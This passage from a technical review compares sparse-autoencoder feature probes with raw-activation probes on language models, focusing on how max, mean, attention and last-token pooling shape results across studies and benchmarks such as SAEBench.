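The averages have no entry for max-pooled raw activations, the baseline Bricken and colleagues used, because the table lacks that column, although the paper's text refers to it. Kantamneni and colleagues may have run the experiment and left the column out, since the table's caption defines the mean and the maximum as taken "across activation dimensions", which would fit raw activations. The closest method in the table is a probe that compresses each token to 20 numbers and joins the results. Its AUC on the physics questions is only 0.541, but the compression and the joining may be the cause, so the result is weak evidence of how max-pooling would perform.

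The published code offers no quick way to fill this gap. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package that adapts the paper's code for other SAEs, documents three settings (normal, few examples and unbalanced classes) but no test that pools over tokens.

The gap matters for explaining Anthropic's result. Kantamneni and colleagues criticise the baseline and also suggest that Bricken and colleagues' single dataset may happen to be one of the few where features win. Max-pooled features beat last-token raw activations on about one dataset in five, so a single favourable dataset would not be surprising. But Bricken and colleagues compared max-pooled features with max-pooled raw activations, and nobody knows how often features would win that comparison on these datasets.

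Without columns for the mean and maximum of raw activations, it is also unclear how much of attention's advantage comes from its learned weights and how much from using every token.

### What the lead authors made of it

Subhash and Josh describe the pooling result as part of a pattern. SAE features looked promising several times during the project, and each time most of the advantage disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. They had wanted the features to win, but they concluded that there is not yet much evidence that SAEs are useful in their current form. They think a future form might be useful.

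The most promising use Kantamneni and colleagues found was checking datasets. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled as grammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences where the vote and the label disagreed, the single feature matched the vote more often than a 128-feature probe, which did considerably better than raw activations.

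This is weaker evidence for features than it seems. The three classifiers were about equally accurate when measured against the vote on all the test sentences, so if the single feature did better on the mislabeled sentences, it must have done worse on the rest. The raw-activation probe had learned the dataset's labels more faithfully, including the wrong ones.

Logistic regression on raw activations also led Subhash and Josh to the mislabelled sentences. They still found features much easier to work with, because the website Neuronpedia already describes them. They also suspect that their substitute, which looks at the tokens where an ordinary probe responds most strongly, would miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest cue in a dataset.

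### Objections to the test

A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post argued that even a perfect SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every feature, might lose this comparison. The commenter gave three reasons:

- The experiments use one layer for every task. If the model represents a concept clearly at layer 12 but not at layer 20, no SAE at layer 20 can have a feature for it. A raw-activation probe can still manage by combining many weak clues.
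- The model may not represent some concepts as a single direction at any layer, for example whether one sentence follows from another.
- Some concepts may combine more features than $k$ allows, while a raw-activation probe can use every dimension.

In the replies, one commenter agreed that the choice of layer somewhat favours raw activations and could make a big difference, but would be surprised if it did. Nobody in the exchange tested this. Gallifant and colleagues' toxicity results offer a little evidence, since layer 20 of the 9B models was the best of their three layers for both features and raw activations. That is only one task, and a fairer version of the quiver would choose the layer separately for each method and dataset.

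The limit on $k$ may matter more once features are pooled. In the last-token experiments, AUC rose with $k$ on almost every dataset, so using more than 128 features would probably have raised it further even there. A max-pooled text has many more active features than a single token, so useful ones are more likely to fall outside the top 128. Gallifant and colleagues set no such limit. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that further tuning might let SAE features outperform the baselines, but argue that researchers should then put the same effort into the baselines.

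The commenter also noted that raw-activation probes can use nonlinear methods. That is true of the main experiments, where two of the five baselines were boosted trees and a neural network. It applies less to the pooling test, where the last-token baseline is logistic regression and the attention probe is nonlinear only in how it weights tokens.

The commenter also thought the results provide little evidence about how well SAEs serve their main purpose, which is to discover concepts nobody has thought to look for. Another commenter agreed but still saw the results as bad news, because a tool that misses the concepts people want to detect is less useful in practice. The second point matters more for classification, where the label is known in advance.

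### Do the positive and negative results conflict?

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue in their survey that the results of Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues need not conflict, because the first study used a last-token baseline and the second added one that can use every token. They conclude only that the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% shows that the baseline matters within one study, not that it explains the whole difference between the two.

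The averages suggest that the choice of baseline isn't the whole explanation. If it were, Kantamneni and colleagues should have found that max-pooled features beat the weaker baseline, last-token raw activations. Instead, the features averaged 0.924 and the baseline averaged 0.934.

The choice of tasks could account for much of the rest. Gallifant and colleagues worked mostly with toxic messages, unsafe instructions and other short texts in which particular words give the label away. The closest matches among the 46 datasets are hate speech and the two sets of tweets. On those three, the average AUCs are:

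| | Last token | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.702 | 0.796 (maximum) |
| Raw activations | 0.740 | 0.813 (attention) |

Pooled features beat last-token raw activations by 0.056. When both use the same tokens, however, features lose by 0.038 at the last token and by 0.017 across all tokens. On tasks like these, Gallifant and colleagues' result and Kantamneni and colleagues' result can both appear in the same data.

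Three datasets are too few to settle the question, and the two studies differ in how they pool and select features. To find out which difference matters, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose testing several SAEs with the same set of selection rules and comparing them with raw-activation probes given the same labels and amount of tuning. Until someone runs that experiment, they advise anyone predicting a known label to start with a well-tuned probe on raw activations. They see a stronger case for an SAE when the same features can serve many questions.

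## Is attention pooling a fair opponent for max-pooled features?

When Kantamneni and colleagues let raw-activation probes use attention pooling, the win rate of SAE features fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. The comparison is fair for someone who only needs the most accurate classifier, but it is a poor way to measure what the SAE contributes, because the two probes differ in both pooling rule and input.

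### Why raw activations need something like attention

If attention pooling on raw activations beats max-pooled SAE features, someone building a classifier has no reason to add an SAE to improve accuracy. They needn't care that attention pooling is learned and max pooling is fixed.

A classifier on raw activations also needs some way to pick out the tokens that matter, and taking the maximum of each dimension depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Attention pooling avoids this dependence because it uses the activations only through the products $q \cdot x_t$ and $v \cdot x_t$. Applying the same rotation to every activation and to $q$ and $v$ leaves all the scores unchanged.

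The mean doesn't depend on the axes either, but it dilutes brief signals. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) quantifies this in an idealised task where a few of a text's $L$ tokens carry a signal and all of them carry noise. To separate the classes perfectly, a linear classifier on averaged tokens needs signal strength that grows like $\sqrt{L}$, while attention needs only about $\sqrt{\log L}$. Ignoring constants, these are about 32 and 2.6 for a text of 1,000 tokens. The attention result assumes the best possible $q$ and $v$, which a probe trained on a few hundred texts may not find.

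Max-pooled features have a similar advantage over the mean, so comparing them with averaged raw activations would handicap the raw activations on any task where few tokens matter.

### What the comparison mixes together

Separating the effect of the SAE from the effect of the pooling rule takes four probes. These are the average AUCs over the 46 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues list, using the SAE with an L0 of 408:

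| | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.934 (last token) | 0.940 (attention) |
| SAE features | 0.924 (maximum) | not tested |

Write $R$ for raw activations and $S$ for SAE features. The published comparison is between the top right and bottom left cells, and it splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{learned}} - S_{\text{fixed}} = (R_{\text{learned}} - S_{\text{learned}}) + (S_{\text{learned}} - S_{\text{fixed}})$$

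The first bracket is the effect of the input, and the second is what features would gain from a learned pooling rule. They sum to 0.016. If attention pooling raised the features to 0.930, the input would account for 0.010 of the total and the pooling rule for 0.006. If it raised them to 0.945, features would be the better input. Telling these cases apart requires the fourth probe.

The scores on individual datasets suggest that the fixed maximum causes part of the gap. Attention on raw activations beats max-pooled features on 25 datasets, loses on 11 and ties on 10. Seven datasets where attention leads by at least 0.06 account for about 80% of the net difference. On six of these, including the physics questions and the sentence pairs, the features scored higher when taken from the last token than when max-pooled, so a learned weighting might have recovered information that max-pooling lost.

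Kantamneni and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting both features and raw activations fall back on a last-token probe. If each takes its better published test score on every dataset, features average 0.934 and raw activations 0.944, so the gap shrinks from 0.016 to 0.010. Both averages are slightly too high, because a practitioner has to choose a probe before seeing the test scores. The fallback is cruder than attention because it applies one rule to a whole dataset, while attention can weight the tokens of each text differently.

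### How good are attention probes on raw activations?

The mismatch would matter most if attention pooling were far better than simpler rules. Two studies of raw activations suggest that it usually isn't.

EleutherAI compared attention, mean and last-token probes at three layers in each of Google's small Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B models. It used 11 datasets from the published code of Gallifant and colleagues, plus the datasets with one label per text from the study by Gurnee and colleagues. Mean probes usually beat last-token probes on the Gallifant datasets, but the reverse was usually true on the Gurnee datasets.

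An attention probe with one head, the kind Kantamneni and colleagues used, had mixed results against mean pooling overall but beat it on Gurnee and colleagues' datasets. With eight heads, the probe beat mean pooling on most datasets, but it still wasn't clearly better than last-token reading on Gurnee and colleagues' datasets. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes are mostly comparable to either mean pooling or last-token reading, whichever suits the dataset.

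Gallifant and colleagues gave their raw-activation baseline only the last token. EleutherAI's results for the first group of datasets, on the same layers of Gemma 2 2B, indicate that averaging the tokens would usually have made this baseline stronger, without any learned weights. EleutherAI didn't test sparse autoencoder features, so it is unknown whether the stronger baseline would have matched them.

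In these experiments, other factors can easily be mistaken for an effect of pooling. EleutherAI's probe adds a learned bias for each token's position, and when that bias grows extremely large, the probe becomes equivalent to last-token reading. In principle, it should therefore never do much worse than last-token reading, yet it did on some of Gurnee and colleagues' datasets. Training was presumably the cause, since the probe could have represented the better solution.

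The optimiser, the algorithm that fits the weights, also affects the comparison. EleutherAI's mean probes improved when trained with LBFGS instead of AdamW. The eight-head attention probe beat the AdamW-trained mean probe on every dataset, but it beat the LBFGS-trained mean probe only on most of them. A comparison between attention and max-pooled features would also partly reflect the choice of optimiser if one side used AdamW and the other used a standard logistic regression solver.

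McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. They used raw activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, trained on synthetic text, and tested on six outside datasets, including medical records and attempts to provoke harmful answers. They tried six rules:

- the last token's score
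- the mean of the token scores
- the highest token score
- the highest average over 40 tokens in a row
- attention pooling
- a "softmax" probe.

The softmax probe uses one learned vector $\theta$ both to score the tokens and to weight them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot x_t/5}}{\sum_s e^{\theta \cdot x_s/5}}$$

This is attention pooling with $q$ fixed at one fifth of $v$, so it has no more weights than the mean. (The softmax rule of Tyagi and Heimersheim, by contrast, has no learned weights.)

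Attention did best, with an average AUC above 0.95 on the development data, but its lead over softmax and the mean was small, and softmax scored slightly higher on the final test sets. The last-token rule did consistently badly. The two maximum rules came close to the leaders only on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words indicate the label there. McKenzie and colleagues think attention, softmax and the mean did better because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

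On tasks like this, mean-pooled raw activations would have been nearly as strong a baseline as attention-pooled ones. Most of the benefit came from using every token, and the learned weights added little. This makes the comparison with attention pooling seem less unfair, though the finding may not carry over to tasks where only a few tokens matter.

### Which of the four probes have researchers tried?

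Most studies that found an advantage for features have pooled raw activations only by fixed rules. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*) used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE of about 512,000 features to detect harassment, violence and wrong answers, and to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Like Bricken and colleagues, they found that max-pooled features outperformed raw activations. For the raw activations, they used the last token, which worked substantially better than averaging all the tokens' activation vectors after scaling them to the same length. Neither method can adapt to the task, so their result is a good candidate for a retest with attention pooling.

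Tyagi and Heimersheim came closest to testing each pooling rule on both raw activations and SAE features for whole texts. Their 13 probes for spam and dishonesty included four fixed pooling rules on raw activations, the same four on SAE features, and attention pooling on raw activations. The only combination they left out was attention pooling on SAE features.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* appears to be the only published attempt from 2025 or 2026 to train attention over SAE features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a detector of personal information for Rakuten, a Japanese technology firm. It trained attention probes on both raw activations and SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B, using EleutherAI's design with small changes. Plain SAE probes, which classify each token from its own features, beat both attention probes on real user messages, even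 though Goodfire tuned the attention probes extensively.

| | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Bricken and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, Tillman and Mossing, EleutherAI, McKenzie and colleagues, Tyagi and Heimersheim | Kantamneni and colleagues, EleutherAI, McKenzie and colleagues, Tyagi and Heimersheim, Goodfire (single tokens) |
| SAE features | Bricken and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, Tillman and Mossing, Tyagi and Heimersheim | Goodfire (single tokens) |

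Goodfire's result is weak evidence for the last cell. Its probes decide whether each token belongs to a name, address, phone number or email address, so they don't have to compress a whole text into one vector. The plain SAE probe was also a random forest, which combines many decision trees, while the attention probes ended in a linear layer and were trained with extra weight on rare classes. The attention probes may have done worse for any of these reasons.

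The matched study that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose would vary the pooling rule and the classifier's capacity while keeping the model, layer and data the same. It would also need a fixed pooling rule that makes sense for both inputs, such as the mean or the highest token score, which McKenzie and colleagues used. The maximum of each dimension doesn't make sense for both.

### What would attention over features cost?

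Attention pooling doubles the number of weights, because the probe learns $q$ as well as $v$. For Gemma 2 9B, whose raw activations have 3,584 dimensions, the counts are as follows, leaving out the offset:

| Input | Fixed rule | Attention, one head |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| 128 selected features | 128 | 256 |
| All 16,384 features | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| All 131,072 features | 131,072 | 262,144 |

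Kantamneni and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 texts per dataset, so attention over a full SAE would have had between 32 and 256 times as many weights as examples. Attention over 128 selected features would have had 256 weights, far fewer than their raw-activation probe had. Choosing those 128 is difficult, because under the usual ranking, a fixed pooling rule would determine which features are available to the learned one.

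Computing the token weights from raw activations and applying them to features would reduce that problem. The query would have 3,584 parameters and the value vector 128. An experimenter could also take the token weights from a trained raw-activation probe, freeze them, and use them both to select the features and to pool them. The two probes would then weight every token identically and differ only in whether they use its raw activations or its features. The weights would still favour raw activations somewhat, because they were trained for them.

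The number of weights doesn't fully explain how much data a learned rule needs. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling did best on small training sets, and that attention and softmax pooling overtook it only with enough data, even though softmax has exactly as many weights as the mean. A rule that weights tokens while it is still learning what to look for can settle on the wrong tokens early.

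Attention training can also produce different probes from different random starts, whereas logistic regression with an L2 penalty on pooled values has a single best solution. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by training three attention probes on raw activations from different random starts and averaging their scores. This is sensible, but averaging several classifiers often improves accuracy by itself, so comparing the averaged scores with those of a single feature probe would add another mismatch.

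Attention would also make a feature probe harder to interpret. With max-pooling, each feature contributes its weight times its highest value, and we can look up the token where that value occurred. With attention, a feature can change the score through the query even if its value weight is zero.

McKenzie and colleagues give an example of this with raw activations. The value vector scored the word "jammer" as high-stakes, but the query put most of the attention on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes. Suppose an SAE had a feature for jamming devices, with a value of 2 at "jammer", and one for research, with a value of 3 at "research". Suppose also that the value weights are 1 for jamming and 0 for research, and that the text contains only these two tokens. With equal token weights, the score is 1.0. If the query gives the research feature a weight of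 1, "research" takes 95% of the attention and the score drops to 0.09. Someone who read only the value weights would conclude that the research feature played no part. A max-pooled probe could use the research feature to lower the score only by giving it a negative weight, which a reader would see.

Token weights offer another kind of explanation by showing which tokens the probe weights most heavily. On a collection of short biographies, EleutherAI's one-head probe attended to gender-related words, which could alert someone that the probe is using a shortcut. But EleutherAI found that probes with more heads generally spread their attention over more tokens, so the most accurate probes, which had eight heads, are harder to explain by pointing to a few words.

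## Does pooling help SAE probes on new kinds of text or with few examples?

People who train probes often have only a few labelled texts and need the probe to work on texts unlike them. Researchers most hoped SAE features would help in these two conditions, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested both with features from the last token alone and found no overall improvement. Pooling could help, because it can capture evidence from anywhere in an unfamiliar text, or hurt, because it also gives the probe more features that match the labels by chance.

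### Harmful intent in altered prompts

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test of how well probes for harmful intent, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, work on unfamiliar prompts. The training prompts combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and included harmless requests that chatbots often refuse by mistake. Smith and colleagues also altered many prompts to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful, and they used some kinds of alteration only in the unfamiliar set. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar prompts.

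Max-pooling was generally better than reading the features at one fixed position, the marker that closes the user's turn, but only by a small margin. The researchers suggest that the model itself collects information about harm at that marker, which would leave little for pooling to add.

A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature matched this, even on the training prompts. Probes with more features fitted the training prompts almost perfectly. This took about 20 features according to the post's summary, but according to its results section the gap mostly closes with five or more. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes still did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probe, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected.

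The post doesn't say which pooling rule the raw-activation probe used. A weak baseline could explain the result in Gallifant and colleagues' study, but not the result here. A better rule could have raised the baseline's score by at most 0.001, and raw activations did better even if the rule was poor.

Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAE probes did worse than probes on raw activations because the SAEs had never been trained on replies written by the chat model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap. Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, whereas biology text had helped on most of Anthropic's test sets.

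### What pooling can't restore

The more serious problem for pooling is what the SAE discards. As noted earlier, linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ fell short of probes on $x$ mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The same was true after fine-tuning:

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

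Fine-tuning closed about half the gap for probes on a few features but only a fifth of the gap for reconstructions. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly concentrated the concept in fewer features and recovered little of the information the SAE had discarded. But the evidence is weak, because Smith and colleagues say their setup may be very noisy.

If two texts have the same SAE features at every token, every pooling rule gives them the same vector, however much their raw activations differ. Pooling can still recover information that the SAE loses at one token if another token carries it in a form the SAE keeps. There can't have been enough such cases in this experiment, because the max-pooled probes still trailed on unfamiliar prompts.

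Tillman and Mossing provide evidence about where the encoder causes the loss. They also trained probes on pre-activations, the values an encoder computes before it sets low ones to zero. The encoder computes 512,000 of these for each token, so this step should lose almost no information. Probes that classified film reviews from the last token did about as well on pre-activations as on raw activations.

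With max-pooling, it made no substantial difference whether they used features or pre-activations. There is a simple reason for this. After training, they had replaced the SAE's TopK step with a threshold shared by all features, which never changes the order of two values. If $u_{t,i}$ is the pre-activation of feature $i$ at token $t$, then

$$\max_t \sigma(u_{t,i}) = \sigma\big(\max_t u_{t,i}\big)$$

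The threshold therefore changes a pooled value only if the feature stays below it at every token in the text. At a single token, nearly every feature is below the threshold, so it removes far more than it does after pooling. This may be one reason max-pooling helps SAE features in particular.

Other losses come from the directions an SAE has learned. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. The training examples might combine concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test examples combined 1 with 3. SAEs did badly on the new combinations. The problem remained when the researchers kept an SAE's decoder directions but replaced its encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code separately for each input. With the true directions, the same algorithm recovered the concepts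 almost perfectly, so the SAE's directions must have been wrong.

A harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise is also a new combination of familiar parts. If real SAEs fail on it for the same reason, we need to train better SAEs, and changing the pooling rule would help little. Results on real activations give this some support. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested eight datasets with Gemma 2 2B, and on all of them, a separate search for each input using a learned set of directions beat TopK SAEs.

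Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, interpreted the DeepMind result differently. Marks expects that sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE split activations into human concepts with nothing missing, because limiting a probe to a few features is only a form of regularisation. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person choose which features the probe may use. One of the researchers behind the result replied that scores slightly below the baseline would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

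### Raw activations on unfamiliar attacks

Later studies found that probes on raw activations don't always score close to 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the last token's raw activation in the last layer. With Llama 3.1 8B and one pair of training datasets, accuracy was 99.5% on prompts similar to the training data, but fell to 86.0% on a new set of harmless prompts and to 41.7% and 29.0% on two new sets of harmful prompts. The researchers traced much of the problem to surface cues, such as the way instructions are phrased and words like "kill" in harmless questions about software.

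Their results contradict those of Smith and colleagues less than they appear to. Each of the new test sets had only one class, so accuracy depends entirely on the cutoff, which does not affect AUC. Smith and colleagues had also removed some surface cues and trained on altered prompts.

Their unfamiliar prompts may also have resembled the training data more than intended. They trained on HarmBench, and part of the unfamiliar set came from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that these two collections lie close together in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin's probe detected 71.1% of the harmful requests in the two collections when each was held out of training separately, but only 44.6% when both were held out together.

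Fomin also compared raw activations with SAE features, training on all but one of 17 datasets and testing on the one left out. The probes read a single token and did no pooling:

| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AUC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |

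The last row shows features beating raw activations on unfamiliar data, which is rare, but the cutoff may again be the reason. The raw-activation probe on Gemma had an AUC of 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama 3.1 8B, although its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. It evidently ranked the prompts well but put the cutoff in the wrong place.

The choice of token also mattered. When Fomin read the features at the last token of the formatted prompt, four tokens after the end of the user's message, their average AUC on datasets with both classes rose from 0.867 to 0.904. But the share of the most influential features that depended on one particular dataset also rose, from 30% to 46%. Raw activations were more stable overall, but the same change of token cut their accuracy on one set of email attacks from 71% to 29%. Pooling would avoid relying on one position, but it is an open question whether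 it would also bring in more dataset-specific features. The bioweapons probe that Bricken and colleagues trained on synthetic prompts is a reason to worry that it would.

### Prompting the model to do the pooling

Tillman and Mossing tested an alternative called prompted probing. They add a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and read the raw activation at the last token. The question leads the model to gather relevant evidence at that token, so attention does much of what a pooling rule would do. This takes additional computation because the model has to process the question.

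With plenty of labels, prompted probes and max-pooled features did about equally well, and both generally beat raw activations from the last token without a question. Max-pooling made raw activations perform worse. This result provides the comparison missing from Kantamneni and colleagues' table, though only for one model, and it agrees with the argument about arbitrary axes. But Bricken and colleagues found that max-pooling greatly helped raw activations on synthetic prompts, so the effect must depend on the model or the task.

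The exception was film reviews, where max-pooled features did worse than last-token probes when labels were few. The feature probe improved when it used only the last token. Tillman and Mossing think the model summarises sentiment at the end of a review, so the other tokens mostly add noise. If so, the pooling rule, not the SAE, caused the poor result.

To test unfamiliar texts, they used their sets of harassing and violent passages. They trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and they also tested how well probes transferred between single messages and conversations. In two of the four cases, max-pooled features generalised worse than last-token raw activations, mainly when the language changed. Prompted probes matched or beat the last-token probe in all four cases.

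"Worse" here means worse than a probe that did equally well on familiar texts, which is how Tillman and Mossing matched the probes they compared. For example, if a feature probe needs 50 positive examples to reach an AUC of 0.90 on English passages and a raw-activation probe needs 200, the comparison is between those two probes on the other languages. The feature probe could do worse on those languages and still be the better choice for someone with only 50 examples.

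The language result conflicts with Anthropic's, where features had their clearest lead on translated and encoded prompts. The SAEs' training data may explain the difference. Anthropic trained its SAE largely on biology text, while Tillman and Mossing used no data related to their tasks. The tests also measured different things, since Anthropic compared scores directly. With so few test sets in either study, it is hard to say whether pooled features work well when the language changes.

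Combining the two methods brought little benefit. On harassment, max-pooled features without a question already did roughly as well as the best combination of features and a question. That makes sense if both methods gather the same evidence. With raw activations, however, a question seems to help even when the probe pools. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added short instructions to prompts and tested probes on datasets absent from their training. These are the average gains in AUC, in percentage points, over the same probe without an instruction:

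| Pooling rule | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Maximum with several heads | 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Instructing the model to classify the input helped even when the instruction didn't describe the task. For probes that read a single token of Llama, asking the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUC by 3.8 points, and asking it to choose between "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, raised it by 3.6. An unrelated fact about the ocean lowered it by 0.1. David and Fomin conclude that being asked to classify matters more than the stated criterion, although the probes caught more attacks at a very low false-alarm rate when the instruction named the real criterion.

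In tests that didn't include SAE features, a 29-token instruction improved almost every raw-activation probe, including ones that already pooled. Pooled SAE features therefore have a stronger baseline to beat on unfamiliar prompts.

### One to ten positive examples

With very few labels, accidental matches become the main danger, and a simple calculation shows how much pooling adds to it. Take an SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 100, and suppose that every feature fires equally often and at random, regardless of the label. At a single token, a feature fires with probability 0.6%. Somewhere in a text of 100 tokens, it fires with probability 46%. With three positive and three negative training texts, the expected number of features that fire in all the positive texts and in none of the negative ones is

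$$16{,}384 \times 0.46^3 \times 0.54^3 \approx 250$$

All 250 look like perfect classifiers and none of them is any use. With last-token reading, the expected number is 0.004.

Adding negative texts quickly rules out these features. With three positive texts and 20 negative ones, the expected number drops below 0.01 even with pooling. Real features fire at very different rates, and common topics make them fire together, so the true numbers will differ. Still, the calculation suggests that anyone pooling features with few positive examples should collect many negative ones. These are often easy to get, since most emails aren't spam and most chatbot replies aren't dishonest.

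Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this kind of imbalance. They trained their 13 probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed number. For spam, they used emails and Gemma 2 9B, with up to 1,750 negatives. For dishonesty, they used replies from Llama 3.3 70B, with up to 340 negatives. The fixed pooling rules were the mean, the maximum, last-token reading and softmax weighting. The feature probes could use 1,024 features.

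The extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. These averages mix inputs and pooling rules, so we can't tell from them whether pooled features benefited more than raw activations, as the calculation would predict. The five probes were also selected after the fact, and someone with three positive examples would not know which five would be best.

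On spam, attention pooling had a lower AUC than the fixed rules when negatives far outnumbered positives. When the classes were balanced, it often caught a large share of the spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Attention pooling has to learn which tokens to weight from the same few examples. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, it outperformed mean pooling only with enough data.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested the spam probes on text messages, which are shorter than emails and written in a different style. For the five best probes with 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negative emails raised the AUC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, both measures got worse. The probes apparently learned more about emails than about spam from the extra examples.

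Another way to get more data is to have a language model write it. For the five best probes, adding one synthetic spam email for each real one raised the AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding many more usually hurt, probably because the probes learned the language model's style. But feature probes kept improving on email spam even when the total number of examples reached 10 or 20 times the number of real ones. This is one of the few signs in the study that features and raw activations respond differently to scarce data.

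Two choices limit how far these results apply. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked, so the task was easier than ordinary spam filtering. They also fixed the probes' settings in advance, because three positive examples are too few to set one aside for validation. A practitioner with so few examples also can't compare max and mean pooling on held-out data, and has to choose between them using what they know about the task. Tillman and Mossing's results on film reviews show that the wrong choice can make an SAE probe lose its advantage.

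Some of the pooling could also be moved into the SAE's training, which needs no labels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on the average activation of passages of 32 to 512 tokens, so the SAE learns to encode averages. One version learns to predict the average of a neighbouring passage instead of rebuilding its own input, which should favour features for a document's subject over features for its wording.

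They compared these with SAEs that encode each token and average the features afterwards. The task was to sort scientific papers into eight fields, using between 1 and 256 labelled papers per field. The version that predicts its neighbour did best on average across these training sizes and on papers from later years, where its accuracy was 82.9%. It differed in both training target and pooling order, so its advantage can't be attributed to pooling order alone. All the probes used SAE features, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaged raw activations would have done as well.

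## Can a benchmark's pooling rule change which autoencoder looks best?

Researchers also use probes to compare SAEs. A common test of a new training method is how well a probe can classify texts from a handful of the new SAE's features. The language model, the texts and the pooling rule are the same for every SAE. But a pooling rule can suit one SAE's features better than another's, so the choice of rule may affect which SAE scores best.

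### How sparse probing became a standard score

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes to find single neurons that respond to a concept. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), Gao and colleagues adapted the method to score SAEs, and a benchmark suite called SAEBench then adopted it. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers check SAEs against labelled texts instead. If one feature out of 16,000 separates French texts from all others, the SAE has learned that concept without being given labels for it.

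Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, defined eight scores, of which sparse probing is one, and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The probing score works as follows:

1. Cut each text to 128 tokens. For computer code, first drop the opening 150 characters, which often contain a licence notice.
2. Encode every token with the SAE, ignoring the start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens.
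3. Average each feature over the remaining tokens.
4. Rank the features by the difference between their class means, keep the top one, two or five, and fit a logistic regression.

The benchmark has 35 yes-or-no tasks from eight datasets: three sets of biographies sorted by profession, Amazon reviews sorted by product type and again by sentiment, GitHub code sorted by programming language, AG News articles sorted by topic, and Europarl documents sorted by language. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and the score is accuracy on the test texts.

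Karvonen and colleagues ignore the special tokens because some SAEs, including Google's Gemma Scope, were not trained on them. Such an SAE could produce arbitrary values for these tokens, and averaging would include those values in every text's result.

SAEBench tried both mean and maximum pooling, and chose the mean because it was slightly more accurate. That is a sensible way to choose a classifier, but for a benchmark it matters more whether the two rules rank the SAEs in the same order, which SAEBench doesn't report. The similar result in *AbsTopK* may not be independent evidence, because its description of the test closely follows SAEBench's.

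The tasks probably explain the preference for the mean. Evidence of the language appears in every sentence of a French document and on nearly every line of a Python file. In the 46 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues list, many labels depend on a name or on how two sentences relate, and the mean was clearly the worst pooling rule for features on those datasets.

SAEBench has since gained another sparse-probing score. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the new score follows the method of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose standard protocol uses only the last token. Researchers who report "sparse probing on SAEBench" therefore need to specify which of the two scores they used.

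### Three SAEs and three winners

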